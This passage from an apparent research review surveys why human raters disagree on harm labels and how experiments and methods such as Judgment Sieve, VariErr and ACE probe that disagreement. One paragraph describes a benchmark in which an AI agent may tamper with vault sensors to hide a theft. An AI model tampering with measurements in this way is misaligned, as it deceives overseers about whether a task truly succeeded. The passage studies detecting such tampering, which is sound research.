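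They looked for differences in values by fitting a rule set to the majority label within each demographic group. In one conversation, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough, which could pass for medical advice. Raters with a college education labelled the reply unsafe, while raters with a high school education or less labelled it safe. Most groups also had rules that identified replies their members considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe. A classifier trained on the overall majority labels would not learn those rules.

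The edit test requires a rater who can label the new text, and Oesterling and colleagues ran it only on language models, so each human rule set rests on how well it fits one person's 350 labels. The bigger problem is that the diagnoses are less secure than the rules, because they depend on how the researchers interpreted those rules. The researchers attributed individual raters' dislike of changing the subject to unclear policy. But they listed the flat-Earth conversation, in which the chatbot also changed the subject, as an example of differing values, because Millennials and older raters had judged it differently. These two diagnoses of the same behaviour illustrate Oesterling and colleagues' own warning that the line between unclear rules and differing values is blurry. They also state that their method reveals which raters disagree on what, "but not why".

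### What finished labels leave out

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements*, distinguish disagreement about toxicity that shrinks when raters get more context, expertise or time from disagreement that doesn't. A dataset usually records ratings under only one set of conditions, so it can't show which disagreements would have shrunk.

Raters' views may also change. Zhang and colleagues count this as a separate cause of disagreement, noting that a person who rates the same comment again after a long time may answer differently because her beliefs have developed. With only one answer per person, researchers cannot tell such a change from a careless mistake.

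The choice of raters determines which disagreements a dataset can show. Arhin and colleagues found that 80 percent of the raters in the Social Bias Inference Corpus, a dataset of about 45,000 posts, identified as white. Of its Black raters, 17.4 percent had disagreed with the final label at least once, compared with 12 percent of its white raters. When few raters come from a group, a post can offend most of that group and still be labeled "harmless" almost unanimously. Recorded backgrounds can also be wrong, since Zhang and colleagues report that some crowd-workers hide their country to qualify for better-paid tasks. Such false records would weaken any measured link between background and ratings.

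Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment in which crowd-workers from 50 countries scored the same social media comments, and nationality significantly affected how hateful the comments seemed. All the raters in PluriHarms lived in the United States, so a prompt that Americans rate alike counts there as one on which people agree, even if Indians or Egyptians would rate it differently.

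## Experiments that repeat, clarify or discuss the judgement

Experimenters can change one condition of a labelling task, collect the ratings again and see which disagreements go away. They can show raters the conversation around a post, let them discuss it, give them a more detailed rule, or ask the same people again months later. If raters stop disagreeing once they see the whole conversation, they lacked information, whereas a disagreement that ends with a more detailed rule depended on how the task was worded. But most experiments change more than one thing at once, which makes their results harder to interpret.

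### Showing raters the conversation

Some posts divide raters because they are hard to understand without context. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, five people rated each tweet for offensiveness, and they split three to two on 28 percent of the tweets. Many of these tweets referred to something outside the text. One read "Should a thrown this clowns bike off the bridge!", and a reader can't tell who the clown is or whether the writer is angry or joking. Other tweets that split the raters were rhetorical questions or outbursts at nobody in particular, and showing raters the earlier messages might not resolve disagreement about these.

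Researchers have tested how seeing those earlier messages affects raters' judgements. For *Toxicity Detection* (2020), one group rated 250 comments alone and a separate group rated them in context. Context changed the group label from non-toxic to toxic for nine comments and from toxic to non-toxic for four. For *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (2021), new raters scored 10,000 posts, each shown with the post before it. Ten raters per post had already scored the same posts without that context. Most scores did not change, and those that did mostly moved toward less toxic. Context can make a comment seem more or less toxic. A rude reply may look like banter after a rude joke, while "Yes, please do" may look like a threat after a violent suggestion.

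The experiment in *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (2021) comes closest to having raters answer the same question twice. The same group labelled about 9,000 tweets, first without context and then, three months later, with up to five earlier tweets as context. The group's label changed for 12 percent of the tweets, and 81 percent of those changes were from toxic to non-toxic.

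Some of these changes may have nothing to do with context, because people also change their answers over three months. But random changes would move about as many labels towards toxic as away from it. Only 19 percent of the changes were towards toxic, so random changes can account for at most about 38 percent of them. The rest must come from context or from the group becoming more lenient over time, and this design can't separate those two causes. When the researchers examined the changes, they did not see context as particularly important in 31 percent of cases. They attributed these to mistakes in one of the two rounds or to tweets so unclear that the raters' choice was arbitrary.

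These experiments show that context changes labels, but not that it makes raters agree more. Suppose 60 percent of raters call a post toxic when they see it alone and 40 percent call it toxic when they see it in context. The majority label changes, but two randomly chosen raters disagree 48 percent of the time in both cases.

### Scoring doubt and disagreement separately

In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) measured disagreement directly by having raters mark a range of acceptable scores for each comment instead of a single score. Raters set each end of the range by comparing the comment with others already placed on the scale. A rater who is unsure how toxic a comment is will mark a wide range, while two raters who are sure but disagree will mark narrow ranges in different places.

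Chen and Zhang calculated two scores from these ranges. Their "ambiguity" score is the average width of the ranges, so it measures how unsure individual raters are, whereas elsewhere in this discussion ambiguity means that a word has several meanings. If rater i accepts every value from lᵢ to uᵢ on a scale from 0 to 1, then

ambiguity = average of (uᵢ − lᵢ).

For the disagreement score, they compared each rater with every other rater:

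agreement of i with j = (share of i's range that lies inside j's range) − (uⱼ − lⱼ).

The subtracted term is the overlap they would expect if j had placed a range of that width at random. They then added up the agreement between raters and reversed the sign, so a higher score means more disagreement, and 0 means as much disagreement as chance would produce. The table shows the scores for three imaginary large groups, averaged over pairs of raters.

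| Ranges marked by the group | Ambiguity | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone marks 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.9 |
| Everyone marks 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| Half mark 0.2 to 0.3 and half mark 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.4 |

The last two groups get the same disagreement score, although everyone in one is unsure and the other is split into two firm camps. Only their ambiguity scores differ. Using both scores can help distinguish unsure raters from firm camps in a single round, which otherwise requires asking people the same question twice. This works only if raters mark ranges that match their actual doubt.

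### Context for doubt, discussion for disagreement

Chen and Zhang proposed that a developer use the scores to choose a remedy for each item. Items with high ambiguity scores get more context. Items with high disagreement scores go to a new group, whose members rate them, discuss them and write guidelines that would prevent similar disagreements. The developer then adds the guidelines to the instructions for everyone.

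They tested both remedies on 50 short comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. Five crowd-workers rated each comment on its own, five others rated it with the comment it replied to, and five more rated it without that comment but with guidelines from the discussions. They ran the same test on 50 pairs of words, which people rated for similarity.

| Remedy | Toxicity | Word similarity |
|---|---|---|
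| Context: change in ambiguity, most ambiguous tenth | −25.7% | −21.4% |
| Guidelines: change in disagreement, most disputed tenth | −11.2% | −22.2% |
| Context given to every item: change in disagreement | +3.54% | +2.06% |

The reductions in the first two rows were statistically reliable, but the worst tenth contains only five of the 50 comments. An item can also land in the worst tenth partly by chance, because its five raters happened to be unusually unsure or divided. It would then tend to score lower with five new raters even if nothing else had changed. But chance alone would not favour one remedy over the other, and among the worst items only context reliably reduced ambiguity and only guidelines reliably reduced disagreement.

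Neither increase in the last row met Chen and Zhang's significance threshold of p < 0.01 (for toxicity, p = 0.026), so the result is suggestive at best. A plausible explanation is that raters who don't know how the people in a conversation relate to each other may mark wide, overlapping ranges. Once they learn that the two are friends, some may settle on "harmless" and others on "still hurtful", so each rater is more certain but the group is more divided. Chen and Zhang similarly suspect that context clarified what was going on in a conversation but revealed differences over what counts as toxic.

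They also simulated the procedure with their collected ratings. Comments in the top tenth for ambiguity received the ratings made with context, other comments in the top tenth for disagreement received the ratings made with guidelines, and the rest kept their original ratings. Average ambiguity and disagreement both fell, but neither fall was statistically significant. The largest change for toxicity was a 6.4 percent drop in ambiguity. The procedure changed the ratings of at most ten comments, so a small effect was likely. When they replaced the ratings of more comments, ambiguity fell further, but overall disagreement about toxicity barely changed or rose. The experiment supports choosing the remedy to suit each comment in the worst cases, but it does not show that doing so improves a whole dataset.

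The guidelines may explain why discussion helped less with toxicity than with word similarity. One guideline said that statements about policies rather than people are not toxic. Raters can apply this easily, but it covers few comments. Another said that "demeaning or condescending" statements are likely to be toxic, but raters can still disagree about what is condescending. When Chen and Zhang gave the guidelines to raters of all 50 comments, average disagreement did not fall.

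### Which disagreements people can talk through

Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, studied the discussions themselves. They recruited 316 crowd-workers for two tasks. In one, workers decided whether an Amazon product review was sarcastic, without a definition of sarcasm. Each review had split five earlier raters three to two. In the other, workers used an official definition to decide whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a particular place.

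The experiment had four stages, each an hour apart.

1. Each worker labelled ten texts alone, highlighted the evidence for each label and predicted how far others would agree.
2. The system put workers into groups of three in which one person disagreed with the other two. They explained their labels in a text chat under made-up names.
3. They discussed the text again. Each worker then privately chose one of the two labels or a third option, "irresolvable", and gave a reason for the disagreement.
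4. Workers saw each other's final answers and said why they thought the group had or had not agreed.

Schaekermann and colleagues looked for factors that predicted whether 308 groups would resolve their disagreements, counting a disagreement as resolved only if everyone in the group chose the same label. The odds of resolution were about 77 percent lower in groups where everyone blamed a fuzzy definition than in groups where no one did. They were about 88 percent lower when everyone thought the answer depended on personal taste, and about 77 percent lower when the text contained contradictory evidence.

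These results fit the idea that people can talk through oversights but not vague or contested cases. After rereading a review, one worker wrote, "I realize the whole review is a joke". However, workers gave their reasons after the discussion, along with their final answers, so failing to agree may have led a group to blame the definition.

The type of task was a poor predictor of whether workers would resolve a disagreement. Workers disagreed more about sarcasm at the start, but they were no less likely to resolve those disagreements, and the estimated likelihood was slightly higher. A developer who assumes that every disagreement on a subjective task is permanent would miss the ones that end when somebody points out an overlooked sentence.

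### Persuasion or conformity

When a group agrees after a discussion, some members may have changed their minds and others may have given in. Schaekermann and colleagues found that groups were more likely to agree when one member wrote much more than another. That member may have had the best evidence, or the others may have stopped arguing. The study also found that the odds of agreement were about twice as high in groups where one member had dropped out, leaving two people with opposite views, as in groups split two against one. Pressure to join the majority would have made agreement more likely in the groups split two against one, so it does not by itself explain why groups agreed.

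The payments make the results harder to interpret, because they gave workers some reason to move towards whatever answer they expected the others to choose. Schaekermann and colleagues promised an extra 50 cents for each case on which the whole group chose the expert answer, which could be "irresolvable". Few cases had an expert answer, so they paid the bonus to every group that agreed on one of the two labels. The private vote and the "irresolvable" option reduced the pressure to agree but did not remove it.

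Confidence in a group's result does not show that its members were persuaded. Schaekermann and colleagues cite research on juries in which members who had to reach a unanimous verdict changed their views more often and reported more confidence in the result. In another study they cite, software that highlighted disagreements led people to align their opinions for reasons ranging from real consensus to appeasement.

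Researchers can tell persuasion from conformity more easily when a question has a known answer. In *Cicero* (2018), crowd-workers argued over several turns about a word-association game, and their individual accuracy rose from 66.7 to 98.8 percent. Conformity alone would not produce such a rise, since groups that followed a mistaken member would have become less accurate. There is no answer key for whether a joke between friends is harmful, so a rise in agreement on that question would be much harder to interpret.

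Agreement can rise during a labelling project for reasons other than a better understanding of the definition. In *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023), pairs of people who knew Myanmar's politics well labelled the same posts independently, and average agreement rose from 68.75 percent to 93 percent by the fourth round. The pairs may have learned the definition or each other's habits. The later posts may also have contained less hate speech, which would raise agreement because two people agree more easily about batches that are almost all harmless.

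None of these experiments shows how much of the agreement on harm labels is conformity. Asking participants again, privately and some weeks after the discussion, would be one way to find out, since people who had only been polite would tend to return to their first answer. Chen and Zhang avoided part of the problem because the people who rated comments with the guidelines had not taken part in the discussions, so no partner could have pressured them. The 11.2 percent fall in disagreement therefore reflects the written guidelines. But a guideline may itself be the result of one member of a pair giving in.

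### Giving raters a detailed rule

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, compared descriptive instructions, under which raters give their own view, with prescriptive instructions, under which raters apply one view that the developer has written down. Descriptive labels work like a detailed opinion survey. The researchers randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20, and every group labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not.

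| Group | Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Control | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Prescriptive | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The detailed guidelines reduced disagreement between pairs of raters from 26 to 6 percent. The agreement and kappa figures imply that the less common label still made up about 17 percent of all labels under the guidelines, compared with about 20 percent under personal judgement, so the improvement did not come from giving nearly every post the same label.

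The control group, which received the short definition, disagreed as much as the descriptive group, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which tweets they disagreed about. Röttger and colleagues infer that people with little guidance fall back on their own views, however the question is worded. A developer who adds a one-sentence definition of harm to a labelling form may therefore believe that annotators applied her definition when they gave their own opinions.

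Raters may agree more under a rule because it clarified the concept, so that they now see more precisely what they already meant by "hateful". Or the rule may have replaced the concept, so that they agree about the guidelines and still disagree about hatefulness. This experiment can't separate the two explanations, because different people answered the personal question and the question about criteria. But the design is meant to replace the concept. Röttger and colleagues describe prescriptive labelling as getting people to apply a specified belief rather than their own, and they leave the choice of belief to the dataset's creator. The guidelines then act as a stipulated definition, which settles cases by decision.

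One further test would have the prescriptive group answer the personal question after finishing with the guidelines. If they then disagreed as much as the descriptive group, the guidelines would have given them a rule to use in place of their own concept of harm. Another test would give a new group equally detailed guidelines that draw the line elsewhere. If this group also reached a kappa near 0.78 but with different labels, the high agreement would show only that people can follow clear instructions. On Fine's account, both sets of guidelines could be acceptable ways to sharpen the same vague word.

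Even detailed guidelines left 6 percent disagreement, and more detail may not remove it. Röttger and colleagues point out that no guidelines can cover every post, so raters must sometimes use their own judgement. They add that even extensive legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation. *Hate Speech Criteria* (2022) notes that experts may disagree even in criminal law, which it treats as the most prescriptive setting.

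The two kinds of instruction also change what a disagreement means. With prescriptive instructions, a disagreement shows that somebody misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines have a gap, and the developer can fix either. With descriptive instructions, it may be a difference in beliefs, which the developer wants to record, or a mistake, and she can't distinguish the two from a kappa score.

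### Asking people to check their own answers

Few datasets record the same person's judgement of an item more than once. VariErr, which Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) introduced in *VARIERR NLI*, is one that does. Its task is natural language inference, with the labels "implies", "contradicts" and "neither". Four annotators gave each of 500 items one or more labels and wrote a one-sentence explanation for every label. They wrote 1,933 explanations in all.

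At least a month later, the same four people read all the explanations for each item, including their own, without being told who had written them. They judged whether each explanation made sense for its label. Weber-Genzel and colleagues called a label an error if none of the people who had chosen it upheld their own explanation.

In one item, the first sentence said that a newspaper's price for preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents" each, and the second said that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose "implies" and explained it with "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper". This annotator rejected the explanation on rereading it, as did everyone else. Another chose "contradicts" because the price was given as 5 or 6 cents, not $5. That annotator also withdrew the explanation later, although two of the other three accepted it. Under the rule for errors, both labels counted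 as mistakes, which left only "neither".

| Labels included | Different labels per item | Agreement (alpha) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.76 | 0.35 |
| Those whose authors upheld them | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Those that most of the other annotators upheld | 1.28 | 0.69 |

The annotators upheld 89 percent of their own explanations. Removing the labels they no longer stood by raised alpha from 0.35 to 0.50, roughly a quarter of the distance to perfect agreement. The rise to 0.69 is less informative, because removing labels that other people reject is bound to increase agreement. After the annotators' own checks, many items still had more than one label, each upheld by someone who had reconsidered it. All 500 items came from a collection of cases that people had already disagreed about, so these figures would probably be different for ordinary items.

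An annotator could withdraw an explanation because she had made a slip, because a colleague's explanation persuaded her, or because she was torn between labels. Weber-Genzel and colleagues can't distinguish these reasons, since everyone read the other explanations before judging. Annotators also answered an easier question in the second round than in the first, because a person can agree that an explanation makes sense and still choose a different label when labelling again. The 89 percent figure may therefore overstate how often people would repeat their labels, and it does not contradict the higher rate of inconsistency that Xu and Jurgens cite.

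In *EVADE*, Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025) replaced the annotators with four language models from the Llama and Qwen families. Each model wrote explanations for every label it could justify, then scored its own explanations from 0 to 1. The models justified nearly every possible label, averaging 2.87 to 3.00 labels per item, compared with 1.76 for the human annotators. The average score was between 0.71 and 0.85 when the models scored explanations one at a time, and between 0.50 and 0.73 when they scored all their explanations for an item together.

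Dropping explanations with low scores brought the models' labels closer to those of 100 crowd-workers per item, unless the cut-off was too strict. Zuo and colleagues also report that removing the errors found by models improved later training more than removing the errors found by people. This is useful for cleaning data, but it provides little evidence about whether a disagreement is real. When a model can argue for every label, its second check shows which arguments it rates as plausible, not whether it consistently favours one label.

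### Four sources of variation in a label

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, built a statistical model of all these sources of disagreement. They borrowed it from survey research, where an answer is a true value plus error. A person who watches three hours of television a day may report two hours in one interview and four in the next. In labelling, the true value belongs to the item, and the model lets it differ from one rater to another. They write the label that rater i gives item j on occasion t as

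Yᵢⱼₜ ~ f(μⱼ + δᵢⱼ, βⱼ, ρᵢ, σᵢⱼₜ),

where μⱼ is the reading of the item that people share and f turns the terms into a label. The table gives their examples for the other four terms, all remarks that raters judge as offensive or not.

| Term | What varies | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item (β) | The item is hard for everyone | "Oh, that's just perfect." Both raters change their answers | More context, clearer task |
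| Rater (ρ) | A rater has a lasting tendency to err | "Whatever you say, boss." One rater thinks sarcasm is offensive but keeps missing it | Training, screening |
| Occasion (σ) | A rater slips on one day | "That's the dumbest thing I've ever heard." One rater answers differently the second time | Breaks, shorter sessions |
| Personal reading (δ) | Raters hold different steady views | "You're being ridiculous." One rater always says offensive and the other never does | None needed if the aim is to record views |

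Asking raters the same question twice separates lasting sources of disagreement from passing ones. It can't separate a personal reading from a rater's lasting tendency to err, because someone who always misses sarcasm is as consistent as someone who always finds it harmless. Annotator Policy Models, which infer a set of rules from each rater's labels, have the same limitation, because a habit of missing sarcasm and a tolerant view of it would produce similar rules. Chew and colleagues separate the two by checking whether the rater stands by her label when she reviews it.

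### Fitting the model to VariErr

Chew and colleagues fitted the model to the VariErr data under two definitions of error. Under the first, a label was wrong if it differed from the item's consensus label, the one whose explanations received the most approval. The log-odds of error varied more between items (standard deviation 0.74) than between annotators (0.30). Ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of error.

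Under the second definition, a label was wrong if the annotator later rejected her own explanation. The pattern reversed, and the figure was 0.05 for items and 1.19 for annotators. The odds that annotators rejected their own explanations were about a third lower on ambiguous items. Chew and colleagues conclude that people see their own readings of ambiguous items as coherent even when others disagree, and that this challenges the common belief that more data would resolve the disagreement.

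The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. An item counted as ambiguous if annotators had accepted explanations for more than one label. An annotator who upholds her own explanation makes the item more likely to count as ambiguous, so some link between ambiguity and upholding follows from the definition. The comparison between annotators also includes only four people, and one unusually strict annotator could produce much of the variation.

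These data give almost no support for the occasion term. Chew and colleagues report a small variation between two "trials", but these are two ways of scoring the same labels, and no annotator labelled anything twice. The first marks a label as wrong if it differs from the consensus. The second counts such a label as correct if its explanation made no sense. The variation therefore comes from the choice of scoring, not from tiredness or distraction.

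### A test for one truth or many

Chew and colleagues also propose a test for whether a task has one shared truth or many personal ones. It uses the second round of VariErr, in which each annotator acted as a judge of every explanation. The model predicts the chance that judge k accepts the explanation that annotator i wrote for item j:

log-odds of acceptance = α + annotator i + judge k + item j + pair (i, k).

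The pair term measures whether a given judge accepts a given annotator's reasoning more often than their general habits would predict. If a task has one shared truth, most of the variation should come from items, because some items are hard for everyone. If people hold personal truths, the variation should come mostly from annotators and pairs.

| Source of variation | If there is one shared truth | If there are many personal truths | Variance in VariErr | Share |
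|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item | Much the largest | Much smaller than annotator and pair | 0.94 | 40% |
| Annotator who wrote the explanation | Small | Large | 0.02 | 1% |
| Pair of annotator and judge | Small | Large | 0.23 | 10% |
| Judge | Small | Can be large | 1.16 | 49% |

Chew and colleagues conclude that VariErr lies closer to many personal truths, but their result matches neither prediction well. Items account for far more variation than annotators and pairs together, whereas personal truths should produce the reverse. The largest source of variation is the judges, who differed in how readily they accepted explanations. A strict judge and a lenient one can agree on an item's correct label and still differ over how good an explanation must be to "make sense".

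The pair term is the best evidence for personal readings, but it could have a simpler source, because four of the 16 pairs consist of an annotator judging her own explanations. If people tend to approve of their own reasoning, this alone would create variation between pairs. Refitting the model without those four pairs would check this. Chew and colleagues mention other explanations, such as two people having learned from the same training examples or sharing a shortcut, and they call their test evidence for personal truths, not proof.

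The result of such a test would change how a developer spends her money. If items account for most of the variation, Chew and colleagues advise her to clarify the items and improve the instructions. If annotators and pairs account for most of it, the advice is to collect repeated ratings and information about the raters, and to train on the distribution of labels instead of a consensus.

Chew et al. and Zuo et al. used VariErr's inference items, so their results don't show which pattern toxicity or safety labels would follow. A developer could find out by having the same people rate the same posts twice, some weeks apart, and explain their labels.

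## Experiments with models that look for rival hypotheses

People in machine learning tell a fable about an army that wanted a program to spot enemy tanks hiding in a forest. Researchers trained a neural network to tell photographs of the forest with tanks from photographs without them. But every photograph with a tank came from a sunny day and every photograph without one came from a cloudy day, so the network had learned to recognise good weather. Real classifiers have failed in the same way, including the skin-cancer classifiers that relied on ink marks.

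A person looking through the photographs might have noticed the weather and asked which difference mattered. Some AI safety researchers want learning systems to do the same, by asking the user to choose when the labels fit several plausible rules. Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*, credit Taylor and colleagues with describing this problem as "inductive ambiguity identification". The ambiguity is in the evidence, not in the meaning of a word, so it is a form of underspecification.

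Asking the user about doubtful cases doesn't solve the problem by itself. Suppose the network has learned the weather rule and the developer asks the user about the pictures the network scores closest to 50 percent. These have medium brightness and perhaps nothing recognisable in them. The user answers "no tank" every time, and the network learns that only very bright pictures contain tanks, which makes the boundary of the wrong rule more precise. It would be far better to ask about a photograph of a tank on a cloudy day, because the tank rule and the weather rule give opposite answers for it.

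### Smiling faces and the word "HAPPY"

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, works on a broader version of this problem. He uses "model splintering" for the breakdown of the concepts behind a system's goal in new circumstances, and "concept extrapolation" for extending those concepts to the new circumstances. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he explained both to the podcast host Filan using the example of energy. Physicists' concept of energy changed with relativity, but the new concept clearly continues the old one.

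Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, published an image benchmark called HappyFaces to test a simple kind of concept extrapolation. In the labelled pictures, every smiling face has "HAPPY" written across it and every unsmiling face has "SAD". A classifier could therefore fit all the labels by reading either the expression or the word. A second, unlabelled set contains all four combinations, including smiling faces marked "SAD". The task is to produce two classifiers, one for the expression and one for the word, although the labels do not distinguish between these features.

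The mix rate is the share of unlabelled pictures in which the word and the expression conflict. A lower mix rate makes the task harder because fewer pictures help to tell the two features apart. The test pictures contain the four combinations in equal numbers, so two classifiers that both read the word would always get the word right and get the expression right half the time. Their average score would be 0.75, so only higher scores are good evidence that the classifiers learned both features. Aligned AI reported a score of 0.925 at a mix rate of 10 percent and an average of 0.903 over mix rates from 0 to 30 percent.

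Once the developer has both classifiers, she can choose between them by asking a person to label a single picture, a smiling face marked "SAD". If the person answers "happy", she keeps the expression classifier, and if the person answers "sad", she keeps the word classifier. Either answer could be right, because someone might want a program that reads text. Aligned AI points out that this uses a person's time better than asking for a label on each unfamiliar picture, since the answer gives information about the goal as well as the picture.

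People chose the number of rival rules. Armstrong illustrated this to Filan with images of one digit above another, where the labelled examples show either two zeros or two ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but any curve of either digit would also be enough to sort the images. The unlabelled data determines which features matter. Many images with a zero above a one make it useful to distinguish top from bottom, while digits whose left and right halves don't match make other distinctions useful. Similarly, a pool of unlabelled posts that included fraudulent emails could bring out the difference between the violence rule and the interests rule, but a pool of stabbings and recipes could not.

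### How ACE makes classifiers disagree

*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) presents a general method for finding rival rules. It starts from spurious correlations, which are links in the training data between the labels and a feature that the developer doesn't care about, such as the weather. The correlation is incomplete if some labelled items break it, for example a few photographs of tanks under clouds, and a developer can then give those items extra weight. If no labelled item breaks it, the correlation is complete, and extra weight can't help because the labels contain no information about which rule is right. In the 1,000 labels on stabbings and recipes, violence and harm were completely correlated.

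ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation) trains two classifiers at once on labelled and unlabelled items. In most of the experiments, they share one pretrained network and differ only in their final layer. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of "harmful" that the two classifiers give to an item. Training then repeats these steps.

1. On labelled items, the training objective penalises both classifiers for giving a low probability to the correct label. Both therefore learn rules that fit the labels.
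2. For each unlabelled item, the program calculates two disagreement scores. The score for "classifier 1 says harmless, classifier 2 says harmful" is (1 − p₁)p₂, and the score for the reverse is p₁(1 − p₂).
3. The program selects the items with the highest scores of each kind. The developer sets how many by choosing a lower bound on the mix rate. With 100 unlabelled items and a bound of 10 percent, the program selects five of each kind.
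4. On the selected items only, the objective penalises the classifiers for not disagreeing confidently enough. For the first kind of disagreement, the penalty is −log(1 − p₁) − log p₂.

The complete objective is

L = (penalty on labelled items) + λ × (penalty on selected unlabelled items),

where λ sets how much disagreement matters compared with fitting the labels. The number of selected items starts at zero and rises during training.

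Suppose the classifiers start with small, accidental differences. Classifier 1 gives a fraudulent email a 0.4 chance of being harmful and classifier 2 gives it 0.7, so the email's disagreement score is (1 − 0.4) × 0.7 = 0.42. A recipe that gets 0.02 and 0.03 and a stabbing that gets 0.97 and 0.98 each score about 0.03. The program selects the email. The email's penalty is −ln 0.6 − ln 0.7, or about 0.87, and training can cut this to 0.10 by moving the two probabilities to 0.05 and 0.95. The classifiers now confidently disagree about fraud but still agree about recipes and stabbings.

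The number of selected items matters because real rival rules agree in most cases. Two earlier methods assumed specific mix rates. D-BAT pushes classifiers to disagree about every unlabelled item, and DivDis pushes their answers to be statistically independent, which implies disagreement on half the items when both features are evenly balanced. Daniels and colleagues prove that ACE's objective gives the correct pair of rules the lowest possible penalty if the developer's lower bounds don't exceed the true rates. If a bound is too high, there are too few real disagreements to meet it, and the objective penalises the correct rules for agreeing on ordinary items. The proof doesn't guarantee that training will find the correct pair, since other pairs may reach the same minimum.

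### Results on birds and tampered sensors

Daniels and colleagues tested ACE on six datasets with complete correlations between two known features, varying the mix rate from 10 to 100 percent. With a lower bound of 10 percent, ACE beat the other methods at a mix rate of 10 percent but got worse as the mix rate rose. With a bound of 50 percent, it beat the other methods at mix rates of 50 percent and above but did poorly at lower rates. DivDis did best at a mix rate of 50 percent and D-BAT at 100 percent, as their assumptions would suggest.

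A developer usually doesn't know how often rival rules disagree on new items. Daniels and colleagues suggest running ACE with increasing lower bounds on this rate and watching the penalty on held-out data, which should jump when the bound passes the true rate. The jump was a strong signal on artificial datasets and a moderately strong one on realistic ones. They admit that their rule for interpreting the jump was ad hoc and that they chose it using information about the right answers.

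They also tested an incomplete correlation using Waterbirds, a set of photographs of land birds and waterbirds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In the training photographs, 95 percent of the birds appear on the matching background. The classifiers received labels only for the type of bird.

| Method | Type of bird, all photographs | Background, all photographs | Type of bird, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
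| Ordinary training | 84.7% | 63.1% | 51.1% |
| D-BAT | 60.2% | 68.7% | 33.1% |
| DivDis | 91.0% | 72.9% | 67.7% |
| ACE, 10 percent bound | 88.9% | 74.0% | 53.9% |
| ACE, 50 percent bound | 92.8% | 90.7% | 70.9% |

The worst group is the combination of bird and background that the classifier handles least well, and ordinary training did little better than guessing on it. ACE's clearest advantage is in the middle column, where its second classifier recognised backgrounds without any background labels. Its lead over DivDis in recognising the type of bird is within the variation between training runs. Aligned AI's idea of asking one question to choose between the classifiers would apply here too, because ACE's output doesn't show which one the developer wanted.

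The test closest to AI safety concerned tampered measurements. In one dataset, sensors report whether a diamond is in a vault, and an AI agent may interfere with them to hide a theft. The sensors are always right in the labelled cases, so "the diamond is there" and "the sensors report that it is there" fit those cases equally well. Daniels and colleagues measured how well each method separated real successes from fakes using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen real success scores higher than a randomly chosen fake one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). A specialised method scored 0.985, and ACE came within 0.01 of it. On a second dataset, of generated stories, ACE beat DivDis and the simpler methods but not the specialised method, which scored 0.961. ACE used less information than the specialised method because it ignored the fact that there were several sensors.

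### Letting a model choose what to label

Three years before ACE, Tamkin and colleagues tried a simpler approach called active learning, in which a program chooses which items people should label next. They started with a model trained on a few labelled items, had people label the items about which it was least confident, and trained it again. Their introductory example is a classifier trained on red squares and blue circles, which could be learning either shape or colour until someone labels a blue square and settles which is correct.

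They compared this with labelling items at random. The gains were largest where unusual combinations were rare and informative.

| Dataset | Task | Gain in accuracy | Labels needed to match random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Land bird or waterbird | 11% | One-fifth |
| iWildCam | Species in wildlife-camera photographs | 9% | 1.8 times fewer |
| Treeperson | Whether a photograph contains a person | 2% | 1.6 times fewer |
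| Amazon | Star rating from the text of a review | 1% | 1.3 times fewer |

On Waterbirds, the least confident predictions were disproportionately about birds on the wrong background, the photographs that distinguish the two rules. When Tamkin and colleagues varied how often birds and backgrounds matched, active learning helped more as mismatches became rarer. Without pretraining, it gave no benefit and sometimes made results worse. Pretraining may matter because pretrained networks already represent the bird and the background as separate features, so a simple classifier can use either one. The models in the study are now old, and even pretraining didn't help on slides of tumour tissue or on satellite images, which differ a lot from the photographs used in pretraining.

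Tamkin and colleagues state that their method needs relatively noise-free labels, a serious restriction when people disagree. In a task with two labels, the model is least confident when its prediction is close to 0.5. This may happen with fraudulent emails that it hasn't learned about or with insults that split raters evenly. Suppose a developer buys 100 labels a few at a time. After five labels on fraud, the scores for fraudulent emails move towards 1 and the program stops selecting them. The scores for insults between friends stay near 0.5 whatever people answer, so the other 95 labels could all go to insults. This could be one reason choosing items by their epistemic uncertainty worked better in the tests by Bickford Smith and colleagues.

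### What one answer fixes when raters split

All these experiments assume that one rule is the intended one and that a label can reveal it. Daniels and colleagues define a concept as a function that gives every input one label, and define one such concept as the desired one. The assumption is reasonable for HappyFaces, since a developer knows whether she wanted the model to recognise smiles or read words, and anyone who understood the task would answer as she would.

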